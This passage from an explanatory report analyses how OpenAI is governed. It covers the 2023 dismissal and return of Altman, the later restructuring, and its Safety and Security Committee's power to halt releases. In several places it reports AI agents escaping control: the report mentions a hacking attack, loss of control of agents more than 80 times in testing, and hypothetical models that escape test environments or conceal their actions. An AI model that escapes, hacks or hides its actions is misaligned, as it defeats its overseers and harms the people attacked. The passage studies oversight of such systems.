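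California can also enforce its memorandum in San Francisco's Superior Court. But the state signed it with the nonprofit Foundation, and the relevant paragraph records that the PBC's charter contains the clause. The paragraph contains no separate promise that the PBC's directors will obey the clause. The attorney general would have a stronger contract claim if OpenAI deleted the clause than if its directors ignored it. In the second case, he would probably have to argue that the Foundation's directors had failed in their duty to supervise the company.

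When California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, it relied on other laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the company had created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair or fraudulent business practices by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He could have brought similar claims against a developer with no nonprofit parent. The suit came four months after the Hugging Face attack, and his office said that OpenAI still had not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI had told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

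An attorney general has no economic stake of his own in a developer, but his state may have a large one. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued despite the state's stake, but members of the public can't force an attorney general to sue, because he decides which cases to bring.

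Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversaw it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an order could halt training as well as releases, and the directors would have to obey it whatever they thought the mission required.

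## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. No investor could outvote the directors, yet by the following Tuesday night they had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

### How the vote became possible

The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors with no equity in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

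The nonprofit had no shareholders, so nobody outside the board could elect or remove its six directors. They controlled OpenAI's for-profit business through a company that the nonprofit wholly owned, as Fan and Nguyen explain, and Microsoft had no vote at either level. McCauley later testified that she had thought of OpenAI as "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

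Removing Altman required four of the board's six votes, and for a long time Sutskever did not expect to find them. In sworn testimony in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Then several directors left in quick succession for unrelated reasons. One who left that year was Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist whose investments could have conflicted with OpenAI's interests. The majority against Altman thus came from chance departures, with no change in anyone's formal rights.

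Sutskever had already told the three independent directors about his concerns, and they asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people they mentioned, and when a lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

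### Five days

On Friday the directors announced that Altman was leaving and that Murati would be interim chief executive. They wrote that they had "the utmost confidence" in her (OpenAI, 2023). Brockman lost his board seat but was supposed to remain as president. He resigned the same day, and three more employees followed, including research director Jakub Pachocki (SiliconANGLE, *AI coup*, 2023). Microsoft learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public did.

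By Saturday, reporters were hearing that the board wanted Altman back because of pressure from investors and employees. Microsoft was preparing in case he did not return. According to The American Bazaar, within 24 hours of the dismissal it had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of OpenAI's staff.

That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that the talks ended almost immediately over practical obstacles. Marketing AI Institute reports that Toner publicly disputes his account, denying that she arranged the call with Anthropic or that the other directors supported a merger.

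The directors had chosen Murati to replace Altman, but she tried to rehire him. On Sunday they replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the video-streaming service Twitch, and she returned to her old job.

On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research lab there. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to join the two men at Microsoft unless the board reinstated them and resigned. The employees also wanted two new lead independent directors and proposed Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Will Hurd. Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

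The two sides reached an agreement on Tuesday night. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. Taylor became chairman of a new three-member board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. When Altman formally returned on November 29, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the board and that an independent committee would oversee a review of the events. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after that review.

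Musk's lawyer later questioned Altman about his conditions for returning. According to California Insider, these included that the old board be removed and that a new one be vetted with the approval of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. If so, Microsoft helped choose the people who would control OpenAI, although it had no right to appoint a director.

### Why the directors gave way

The board kept its legal power throughout the crisis. With Altman and Brockman off the board, four directors remained, so three votes made a majority. Even after Sutskever changed his mind, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could have outvoted him and kept Altman out. They agreed to Altman's return because they risked being left in control of a company with almost no staff.

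OpenAI depended on a few hundred people who knew how to build its models. An employee who resigns alone gives up her salary and colleagues, and the company can replace her. If almost everyone leaves for the same employer, the team stays together and the old company probably fails. The letter threatening mass resignation helped the staff act together, because each new signature made it safer for the next person to sign.

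The threat also required an employer that could hire all the signatories. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for every OpenAI employee. Few other companies could have hired 700 people over a weekend and given them the computers to continue their work. Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was in cloud services instead of cash, as Fan and Nguyen note, so Microsoft could have given the researchers the same machines at its own subsidiary.

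Nadella testified that he made the offer because he feared a mass departure and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or working for Google or Musk, according to Courthouse News. He publicly promised to continue the partnership with OpenAI, so he didn't have to threaten to cut off its computing. But he also demanded changes to OpenAI's governance, saying that "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing*).

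Many employees also had money at risk. According to press reports at the time, OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell some of their equity to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at a valuation of about $86 billion. The investors were unlikely to pay that price for a company that was losing its researchers, so employees who moved to Microsoft might have kept their salaries but lost the sale. The sale gave employees a reason to want Altman back at OpenAI, and Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave believable.

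It isn't clear how many people signed the letter for the money, and OpenAI denies that money was the reason. Sutskever held equity and testified that he had not worried about losing it. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever said at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Employees could have had both motives, and it's impossible to tell from a letter that nearly everyone signed which mattered more.

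Altman told staff on his return that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer. The directors had yielded before the signatories carried out their threat to leave, so the board never learned how many would have gone.

Employees could use the same power to support a safety body. If nearly all of a developer's researchers refused to continue a training run, the chief executive would struggle to finish it, whatever the board had decided. In 2023 OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive, and the nonprofit's directors had almost no independent support inside the company.

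### Rival accounts of the dismissal

The directors said on the Friday that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered their work. They gave no examples and made no other public case against him while employees were deciding whom to support that weekend.

Toner gave a fuller explanation in video testimony at the 2026 trial. She said the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, and that there was no single cause. The discussions had started when Sutskever confided his concerns to her.

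Sutskever confirmed to the same court that he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had spent about a year gathering evidence and had long discussed Altman's removal with Murati, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His testimony is unlikely to reflect a wish to harm OpenAI, since he still had a financial interest in the company in 2025 and believed it was probably paying his legal fees. But by then he had lost confidence in some of his evidence. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that secondhand reports should lead to further investigation.

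One disputed episode did involve safety. Murati testified that Altman had told her GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review before deployment, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion on that review. But in his deposition, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it. He had believed Murati and had not asked the colleague.

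Altman denies misleading anyone. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he told the court, adding that he felt bad about the misunderstandings.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. They concluded that the previous board had acted after a breakdown of trust, and that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances had not caused the decision. The lawyers found that the previous board had the discretion to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that it had acted hastily, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

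Both sides can find support in this summary. WilmerHale found that the directors' announcement had accurately described their reasons, and Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024). But the summary doesn't say whether Altman had misled them, and the merits of the dismissal depend on that. Taylor and Summers, who supervised the review, got their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back, and one of them had been the employees' candidate. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't check its conclusions against the evidence.

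These accounts all describe a conflict over trust, and none says that the directors dismissed Altman to stop a particular model. They differ on whether he had deceived the board and whether the directors had investigated enough to know.

### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

Much of this testimony became public because Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft. He accused them of betraying a charity to enrich themselves. He wanted the court to remove Altman, unwind the for-profit structure and direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust, according to Ortutay and O'Brien and Fortune (2026). OpenAI said his real motive was his ownership of xAI, its rival.

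Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on May 18, 2026. After less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) explains that whether Musk had met the deadlines depended on whether the alleged harm occurred before certain dates in 2021 and 2022. Musk promised to appeal.

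The verdict therefore did not settle whether Altman had misled the board or whether the directors were right to dismiss him. The trial is useful for understanding the crisis mainly because the participants testified under oath and opposing lawyers could test their recollections.

### A dismissal is not a halt

The crisis is direct evidence about the board's power to replace a chief executive, but only indirect evidence about its power to halt development. The directors did not order anyone to stop a training run or withhold a release, so no engineer had to choose between the board's instructions and Altman's about a particular model.

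Staff might obey a halt more readily than they accepted the dismissal, because a halt can apply to one model for a few weeks, with test results to justify it, and the chief executive keeps his job. But a long halt could cost them more than a change of leadership, especially if they hold common stock without the protection that preferred investors have. The crisis can't show which effect would be stronger.

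The dismissal bears on whether a board would know enough to order a halt in time. The directors complained that they could not rely on what Altman told them. If that was true, they could not have relied on him to report a dangerous model either. In that case, replacing him may have seemed a necessary first step towards effective oversight, even though no model was at issue that week. If they were wrong about him, they removed a chief executive on evidence they had barely checked. A safety body that halts a model on similar evidence could make the same mistake, though a halt is easier to reverse than a dismissal.

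Sutskever testified that executives warned the directors that OpenAI would not survive unless Altman returned, and that they considered this outcome inconsistent with its mission. By his account, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. This was a serious legal position, since a nonprofit director has a duty to the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but he was certain that these did not qualify. Toner was telling the people who ran the company that she was prepared to lose it, and she had not shown them any danger that could justify the loss.

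### Was the board powerless, careless or alone?

Altman's quick return could suggest that formal control is worthless. Fan and Nguyen come close to this view, writing that the backlash "forced the board to reinstate him" and showed the limits of the board's authority. If this view is right, any safety body that opposed a popular chief executive would expect to be forced to back down too.

The rest of the week's events don't fit such a strong conclusion. Altman lost his job as soon as the directors voted. They replaced the interim chief executive who wanted him back, and Altman could not return until they agreed. In exchange for their consent, D'Angelo stayed on the board, Altman and Brockman stayed off it, and the new board ordered a review. If the directors' votes had been worthless, nearly 670 people would not have needed to demand their resignation. Formal control gave the directors a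 strong negotiating position, but not one strong enough to keep Altman out.

A second explanation is that this board had sound powers but used them badly. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", a serious misjudgment for a co-founder who worked with them every day. The directors relied on Murati's evidence and made her interim chief executive, but within two days she wanted Altman back. They also failed to explain themselves to the people whose support they needed most. Nadella, who called the episode "amateur city", testified that he could not get clear answers from them.

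Fan and Nguyen add that some directors had conflicts of interest. D'Angelo was developing Poe, a chatbot platform that they regard as a competitor to OpenAI, though he has described it as more of a collaborator. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and Fan and Nguyen suggest that its ideology may have influenced the two directors. Fan and Nguyen offer little evidence that any of this affected the vote, but the directors had explained so little publicly that employees could easily suspect hidden motives.

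It's harder to say what a competent board would have done differently. If the directors had consulted Microsoft and senior staff, Altman would probably have found out and could have organised his defence before the vote. They could have prepared more evidence in secret, chosen a successor committed to staying, and given staff a detailed explanation on the Friday. Each step would have helped, although lawyers might have objected to publishing accusations the board had not fully investigated.

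The structure may also have lacked support from the people it depended on. OpenAI had put a nonprofit in charge of a company that needed Microsoft's computers and paid its staff partly in equity, and the directors controlled neither the computers nor the equity. Even if the board had handled the dismissal carefully, Microsoft might still have offered jobs and employees might still have acted to protect their share sale. The speed of the response supports this explanation, since Microsoft had a subsidiary ready before anyone could have fully examined the directors' reasons. Piedmont Exedra (2026) places the reinstatement after Microsoft's offer of jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, though that sequence alone doesn't prove that the offer decided the outcome.

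On the available evidence, the directors made serious mistakes, but their position would have been difficult even without them. WilmerHale's findings and Sutskever's own testimony establish the mistakes fairly well. It is unclear whether a better-prepared board would have succeeded.

Some of the missing evidence probably exists. The full WilmerHale report could show what the directors knew and which warnings they ignored. Records of who signed the letter, and when, could show whether employees with large stakes signed sooner than those with little to sell. They could also show whether signatures increased after Microsoft offered jobs. If people with no equity signed just as quickly, the share sale probably mattered less than loyalty to Altman or anger at the board. Microsoft's internal messages could show whether Nadella would have made the same offer if the directors had given him good reasons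 for the dismissal in advance.

A similar dispute at another developer would be more informative. Suppose a board there investigated thoroughly, explained why it was dismissing its chief executive and had a willing successor, but the staff and the main supplier of computing still opposed it. If the dismissal lasted, OpenAI's directors would be mostly to blame for their own failure. They would probably have failed even with better preparation if the dismissal at the other developer was also reversed. The value of formal control would be easiest to see where staff and funders were divided or indifferent, because the directors' vote could then decide the outcome.

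## The OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee

In 2023 a single nonprofit board managed all of OpenAI, and four directors could dismiss its chief executive or, in principle, end a training run. OpenAI has since divided those powers between the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation (PBC) that runs the business. The Foundation chooses the PBC's directors, and one of its committees can halt a release.

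OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, initially to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Taylor chaired it, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, so the chief executive was helping to supervise his own decisions. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later and became chair. In September 2024 Altman left the committee, and the board defined the committee's authority in a resolution that OpenAI has not published.

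### The plan to end nonprofit control

Under the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, the nonprofit would have become an ordinary minority shareholder that ran charitable programmes and had no power to choose directors or block a release. Press reports put its proposed stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain estimates at 9% to 19% of the company. State attorneys general, who supervise charities, would also have lost most of their influence over the business because the charity would no longer have controlled it.

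Opponents of the plan wanted different things. A group of foundations and nonprofits asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to other nonprofits, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. They had a precedent from the 1990s, when nonprofit health care providers became businesses and regulators made them leave their charitable assets to the public. The California Wellness Foundation, which signed the petition, got its money from one of those conversions. Not For Private Gain focused more on control. The petitioners' remedy would have compensated the public but could have left OpenAI with no nonprofit able to stop a release.

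After agreeing to keep the nonprofit in control, OpenAI (2025) told Bonta that its structure had always evolved to serve its mission against competitors "focused on private gain". It may also have kept the nonprofit in control to defend against a takeover. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off a bid by Musk. Not For Private Gain points out that if the nonprofit's directors are mainly loyal to the business, such rights chiefly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

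Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on October 9, 2024. She hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company as financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. California Attorney General Bonta said his own investigation took a year and a half and covered both versions of the plan (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). Both attorneys general agreed not to object in exchange for commitments. California signed its memorandum with the nonprofit on October 27, 2025, and OpenAI completed the restructuring the next day.

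Not For Private Gain considers the result much better than the first plan but much weaker than the structure it replaced. The Foundation only supervises the business, which the old nonprofit managed. The nonprofit also lost its right to govern AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all, but the new agreement removed that exclusion.

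### Who owns OpenAI and who controls it

At OpenAI, economic stakes no longer match control rights. The table shows the position when the restructuring closed, based on the stakes OpenAI and Microsoft announced at the time.

| Holder | Economic stake, October 2025 | Control rights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, about $130 billion, plus a warrant for more shares | Appoints all PBC directors and can remove them; must approve certain acts; its committee can halt releases |
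| Microsoft | About 27%, about $135 billion | Appoints nobody; can join a shareholder vote to remove directors |
| Employees and other investors | About 47% | Appoint nobody; can join the same vote |
| California and Delaware | None | Receive notice of major changes and can go to court |

The Foundation's percentage stake has since fallen. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that the Foundation's stake dropped to about 22% if all of that money bought new shares. The November round probably reduced it again.

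This stake gives the Foundation a financial reason to avoid a halt. If it still owns a fifth of OpenAI and the company is worth $1.25 trillion, a halt that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the Foundation $25 billion, as much as it has committed to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. The charter's mission-only clause should prevent the SSC from considering that loss, but the committee's members also sit on the board that spends the Foundation's money.

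### Appointing and removing the directors

The Foundation's Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint directors. It can remove them by a vote of its own board, without a shareholder meeting. Because it fills every seat, other shareholders can't outnumber its appointees by enlarging the board.

Other shareholders can still remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain, which cites the PBC's charter, they need a two-thirds vote and can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share has one vote and the Foundation owns 22%, removing a director the Foundation supports takes about six-sevenths of the remaining votes. The other shareholders would probably need Microsoft's votes to reach that. If Microsoft's stake shrank in proportion to the Foundation's, the two together hold about 45% of the votes, well over the third needed to block a removal.

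The Foundation also names the replacements. If shareholders removed three of nine PBC directors for halting a release, the Foundation could appoint three more who favoured the halt, and shareholders would have to wait a year before trying again. The shareholders' removal power is more useful for intimidating a particular director than for taking over the board. A director who expects to lose her seat for voting to halt may hesitate, even if she knows that someone with similar views will replace her.

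Nine directors sit on both the Foundation and PBC boards, which is a bigger limit on the Foundation's control. When all eleven Foundation directors attend, a motion needs six votes. To remove a PBC director, the two who serve only the Foundation would therefore need votes from four people who also sit on the PBC board. Not For Private Gain argues that if the directors on both boards are primarily loyal to the PBC, the power to hire and fire is "effectively meaningless".

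One argument for the overlap is that a director who attends the PBC's meetings learns about the business sooner than an outsider would, and a Foundation board full of outsiders might know too little to intervene. But observers can attend the meetings and read the same papers without owing any duty to the PBC's stockholders. The Danish research on industrial foundations also supports separating the boards, although it measured companies' performance, not their safety.

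### Acts that need the Foundation's approval

The Foundation has a veto over several acts as long as it holds Class N stock. According to the California Attorney General's Office, the PBC needs its prior written approval to:

- change its corporate governance guidelines or the article of its charter that states the mission;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create other shares that vote on the election of directors, with some exceptions for Class B stock;
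- change the charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

This list protects the holder's position, like the protective provisions that venture capital investors negotiate. It prevents the PBC from selling itself to a reckless buyer or quietly dropping its mission, but it doesn't mention training or releasing a model, so it doesn't stop the PBC from starting a dangerous training run.

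The Foundation could also give up its control. The memorandum leaves the decision to relinquish the Class N stock, "if ever", to the Foundation's board. Before consenting to a change of control, a new mission or a material reduction in its Class N rights, the Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the proposal. The memorandum gives him no veto, so to block a proposal he would have to persuade the Foundation or ask a court to intervene before the 21 days ran out.

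### What the committee can do

One of the SSC's two main powers over the PBC is to require measures that reduce a model's risks, "up to and including halting the release", even if the model meets the company's own thresholds for release. The committee could therefore halt a release because the tests were poor, or because the company had ignored a danger that no threshold covers.

A contract between the PBC and the Foundation also gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. If the PBC released a model without approval, the Foundation could sue for breach or replace the PBC's directors. The release would not automatically be void, though it might be if the charter required approval. The same nine people sit on both boards, so they could agree to weaken the contract. They would have to send any material amendment to the attorney general promptly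 and give him advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, though the memorandum doesn't specify how far in advance.

Neither Microsoft nor any other investor can abolish the SSC. The Foundation's board can presumably change its members or its mandate, subject to that notice. The only fixed membership rule is that the chair must be a Foundation director who doesn't sit on the PBC's board. The memorandum doesn't prevent Altman, a Foundation director, from rejoining the committee.

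The SSC's chair can attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and receives whatever safety information the PBC's directors get. That information depends on what management reports to the board, so if management doesn't tell the directors that a model is escaping its test environment, the chair won't hear about it either.

The Foundation has a stronger way to get information, because the PBC must give it, free of charge, the staff, research and AI models it reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. On paper, the SSC could have a dozen OpenAI engineers with access to unreleased models check management's safety claims. Those engineers would still be OpenAI employees with careers and shares to protect, so the committee might prefer to hire its own people and rely on the PBC only for access to research and models.

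### Does any of this reach training?

The published documents clearly cover a halt to a release. They are much less clear about internal deployment and training.

| Power | Release | Internal deployment | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSC can require safety measures | Yes, including a halt | Measures probably; a halt is uncertain | Measures probably; a halt is uncertain |
| SSC's contractual approval right | Yes | Probably, if the decision concerns safety | Possibly, if the decision concerns safety |
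| Foundation's written approval | No | No | No |
| Foundation can replace PBC directors | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly |

The best argument that the SSC can stop training rests on its general mandate to oversee safety practices in "model development and deployment", since development must include training. The approval right applies to PBC actions within that mandate, and a decision to continue training a model that conceals its actions is plainly about safety. The power to require measures also doesn't exclude training.

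The phrase "up to and including halting the release" suggests that the drafters saw stopping a release as the strongest measure. The approval right must also be "consistent with current practice" from before the restructuring. If the SSC had never approved training runs, the PBC could argue that the contract gave the committee no new power to do so. OpenAI has not published the contract or said publicly which decisions count as safety and security. The attorney general is entitled to a copy and may already know.

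OpenAI has two safety policies that treat internal deployment differently. Its Preparedness Framework covers models that its staff use. The newer Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to comply with California and European rules, mostly covers models released to outsiders. If the SSC relied on the newer policy to decide what to review, it could miss a model that staff had been using for months. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025, and the document did not mention the SSC's power to stop a deployment. A manager who consulted it during an emergency might not realise that the committee could order a halt.

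The SSC could still influence training indirectly by warning that it won't approve a model if a run continues under unsafe conditions. If the committee needed an immediate halt and the PBC disputed its authority, the Foundation's board could threaten to replace the PBC's directors. Six votes would be enough to replace them, but at least four would have to come from people who sit on both boards.

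OpenAI's Charter also commits it to stop competing with another developer and start helping it if that developer has compatible values, takes safety seriously and is about to build AGI first. Keeping this promise would probably require OpenAI to end some of its own training runs. The settlement requires the PBC to use the Charter's principles, but Not For Private Gain explains that the promise doesn't legally bind the PBC because it isn't in the PBC's certificate of incorporation. The group has asked OpenAI how it would keep the promise.

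### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers comes from Kolter's testimony on May 12, 2026, in the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions its requests for information or more data before a final review had led to a delay. He added that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

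Kolter's testimony is useful evidence because he was under oath and described decisions that changed after the SSC got involved. Rosenbacke and her co-authors want developers to publish figures like this one, which became public only because Musk sued. The informal delays may be more important than the formal ones, since a committee that can hold up a launch by asking for another test doesn't need to confront the chief executive each time.

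Kolter's quoted testimony does not specify which models OpenAI delayed, for how long, or whether the formal requests came before or after the restructuring. A delay of a few days would hurt OpenAI far less than one that let a rival launch first. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse. All the delays he described seem to concern releases, which fits the narrower reading of the SSC's powers.

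The SSC's record on learning about dangers is weaker. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the failures that preceded the Hugging Face attack. After the attack, OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the company's investigation. In its November 2026 lawsuit against the Foundation and the PBC, California alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). If that is right, the SSC had dozens of incidents to ask about, and the public doesn't know how many it heard about.

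The state has also had trouble getting information. Senior PBC managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and OpenAI promised to provide timely information for those meetings. But the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas about the incidents with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri disputes this, saying the company had worked constructively with the attorney general, published detailed technical and independent reports, and faced a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

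### Staff, conflicts and unpublished terms

The September 2026 review by Not For Private Gain, a campaign group, is the most detailed public check of the settlement. The lawyers and advocates who signed it want much stricter control of OpenAI, but it rates several commitments as kept, including the SSC's power to halt releases. Its main criticism is that the Foundation seems to have little capacity to use its powers.

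The group found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the PBC. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and the Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking. By September it still had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

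Taylor's description is partly fair, because only the PBC has the engineers and computers to make a model safer. But the settlement also makes the Foundation responsible for checking that work. A few part-time directors can probably review a finished safety report before a launch, but they would find it much harder to follow hundreds of changing research jobs and notice when one should stop. There is no public evidence that the SSC has staff to help it, though the PBC could have lent it some without announcing it. OpenAI could easily answer the criticism by publishing how many people work for the SSC.

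The group also worries about the directors' business interests. By its count, six of the ten Foundation directors then in office had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined both boards in July 2026. Both banks are OpenAI customers. The settlement requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent but lets the PBC's board decide who qualifies.

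*OpenAI Report Card*, another critical source, describes a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo hold personal stakes. D'Angelo was one of the SSC's first members. These ties give directors reasons to want OpenAI to grow, and the mission-only clause requires them to ignore those reasons. The ties do not show that anyone has approved an unsafe model for money.

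### Christiano's appointment

The settlement gave the Foundation until late October 2026 to have a second director who didn't sit on the PBC's board. On September 9 it appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the PBC's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing frontier models.

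The appointment almost certainly satisfies the requirement. California's text refers to a "current" Foundation director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, but Delaware's version only requires two directors who don't serve on the PBC's board. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum, made during an uproar over safety.

A company that only wanted to satisfy its regulators would be unlikely to choose Christiano. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) puts the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% over three years. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make that risk acceptable, and he says developers should slow down when necessary. California's complaint quotes a sentence about that danger from his statement and attributes it to current and former OpenAI employees.

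The Foundation says its governance is stronger with people who are "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano has the expertise to recognize a weak safety report, and as an observer he can hear the PBC's directors discuss it. He has one vote on the SSC and one of eleven on the Foundation's board. To stop a training run, he would have to persuade people who have spent more time inside the company and may think the danger is much smaller. He wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously other SSC members and OpenAI's leaders took these risks, and that outsiders should judge the company by results they can verify.

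### The mission report and the stock-market listing

OpenAI must also publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring. OpenAI had not published it by September, and as of December it isn't clear whether it has since. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to include the SSC's resources, every time the committee delayed a model, and what management told it about safety incidents. The settlement requires only that the report be public and demonstrate progress, so OpenAI could comply without giving any of those details.

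OpenAI filed confidentially for a public listing in June 2026, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). Its finance chief told employees in August that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. The Foundation's right to appoint directors should survive a listing, because it lasts as long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock and nothing in the memorandum ends it when the company goes public. Bankers or new investors would need the Foundation's written approval to remove it, and California would get 21 days' notice.

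New shares would dilute the Foundation's stake, making it easier for other shareholders to remove a director against its wishes. They would need nearly four-fifths of their votes if the Foundation held 15%, down from about six-sevenths at 22%. Large funds could also buy shares to oppose long halts. The other shareholders would still be unable to choose a removed director's replacement.

The SSC's approval right is less certain because it depends on the unpublished contract. Contracts that give investors special rights often end when a company lists its shares, and outsiders don't know whether this one would. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the right will continue. According to the Economic Security Project, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition wants Bonta, before any listing, to order an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and review whether the Foundation is independent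 enough to protect them.

Bonta can't rewrite the memorandum alone, since ending it requires both sides' written consent. But his promise not to object depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him, and he reserved his other rights. OpenAI must also publish its prospectus before it sells shares. Investors will want to know who can stop the company releasing its main product, so the SSC's contract is one of the first documents they should ask to see.

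## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

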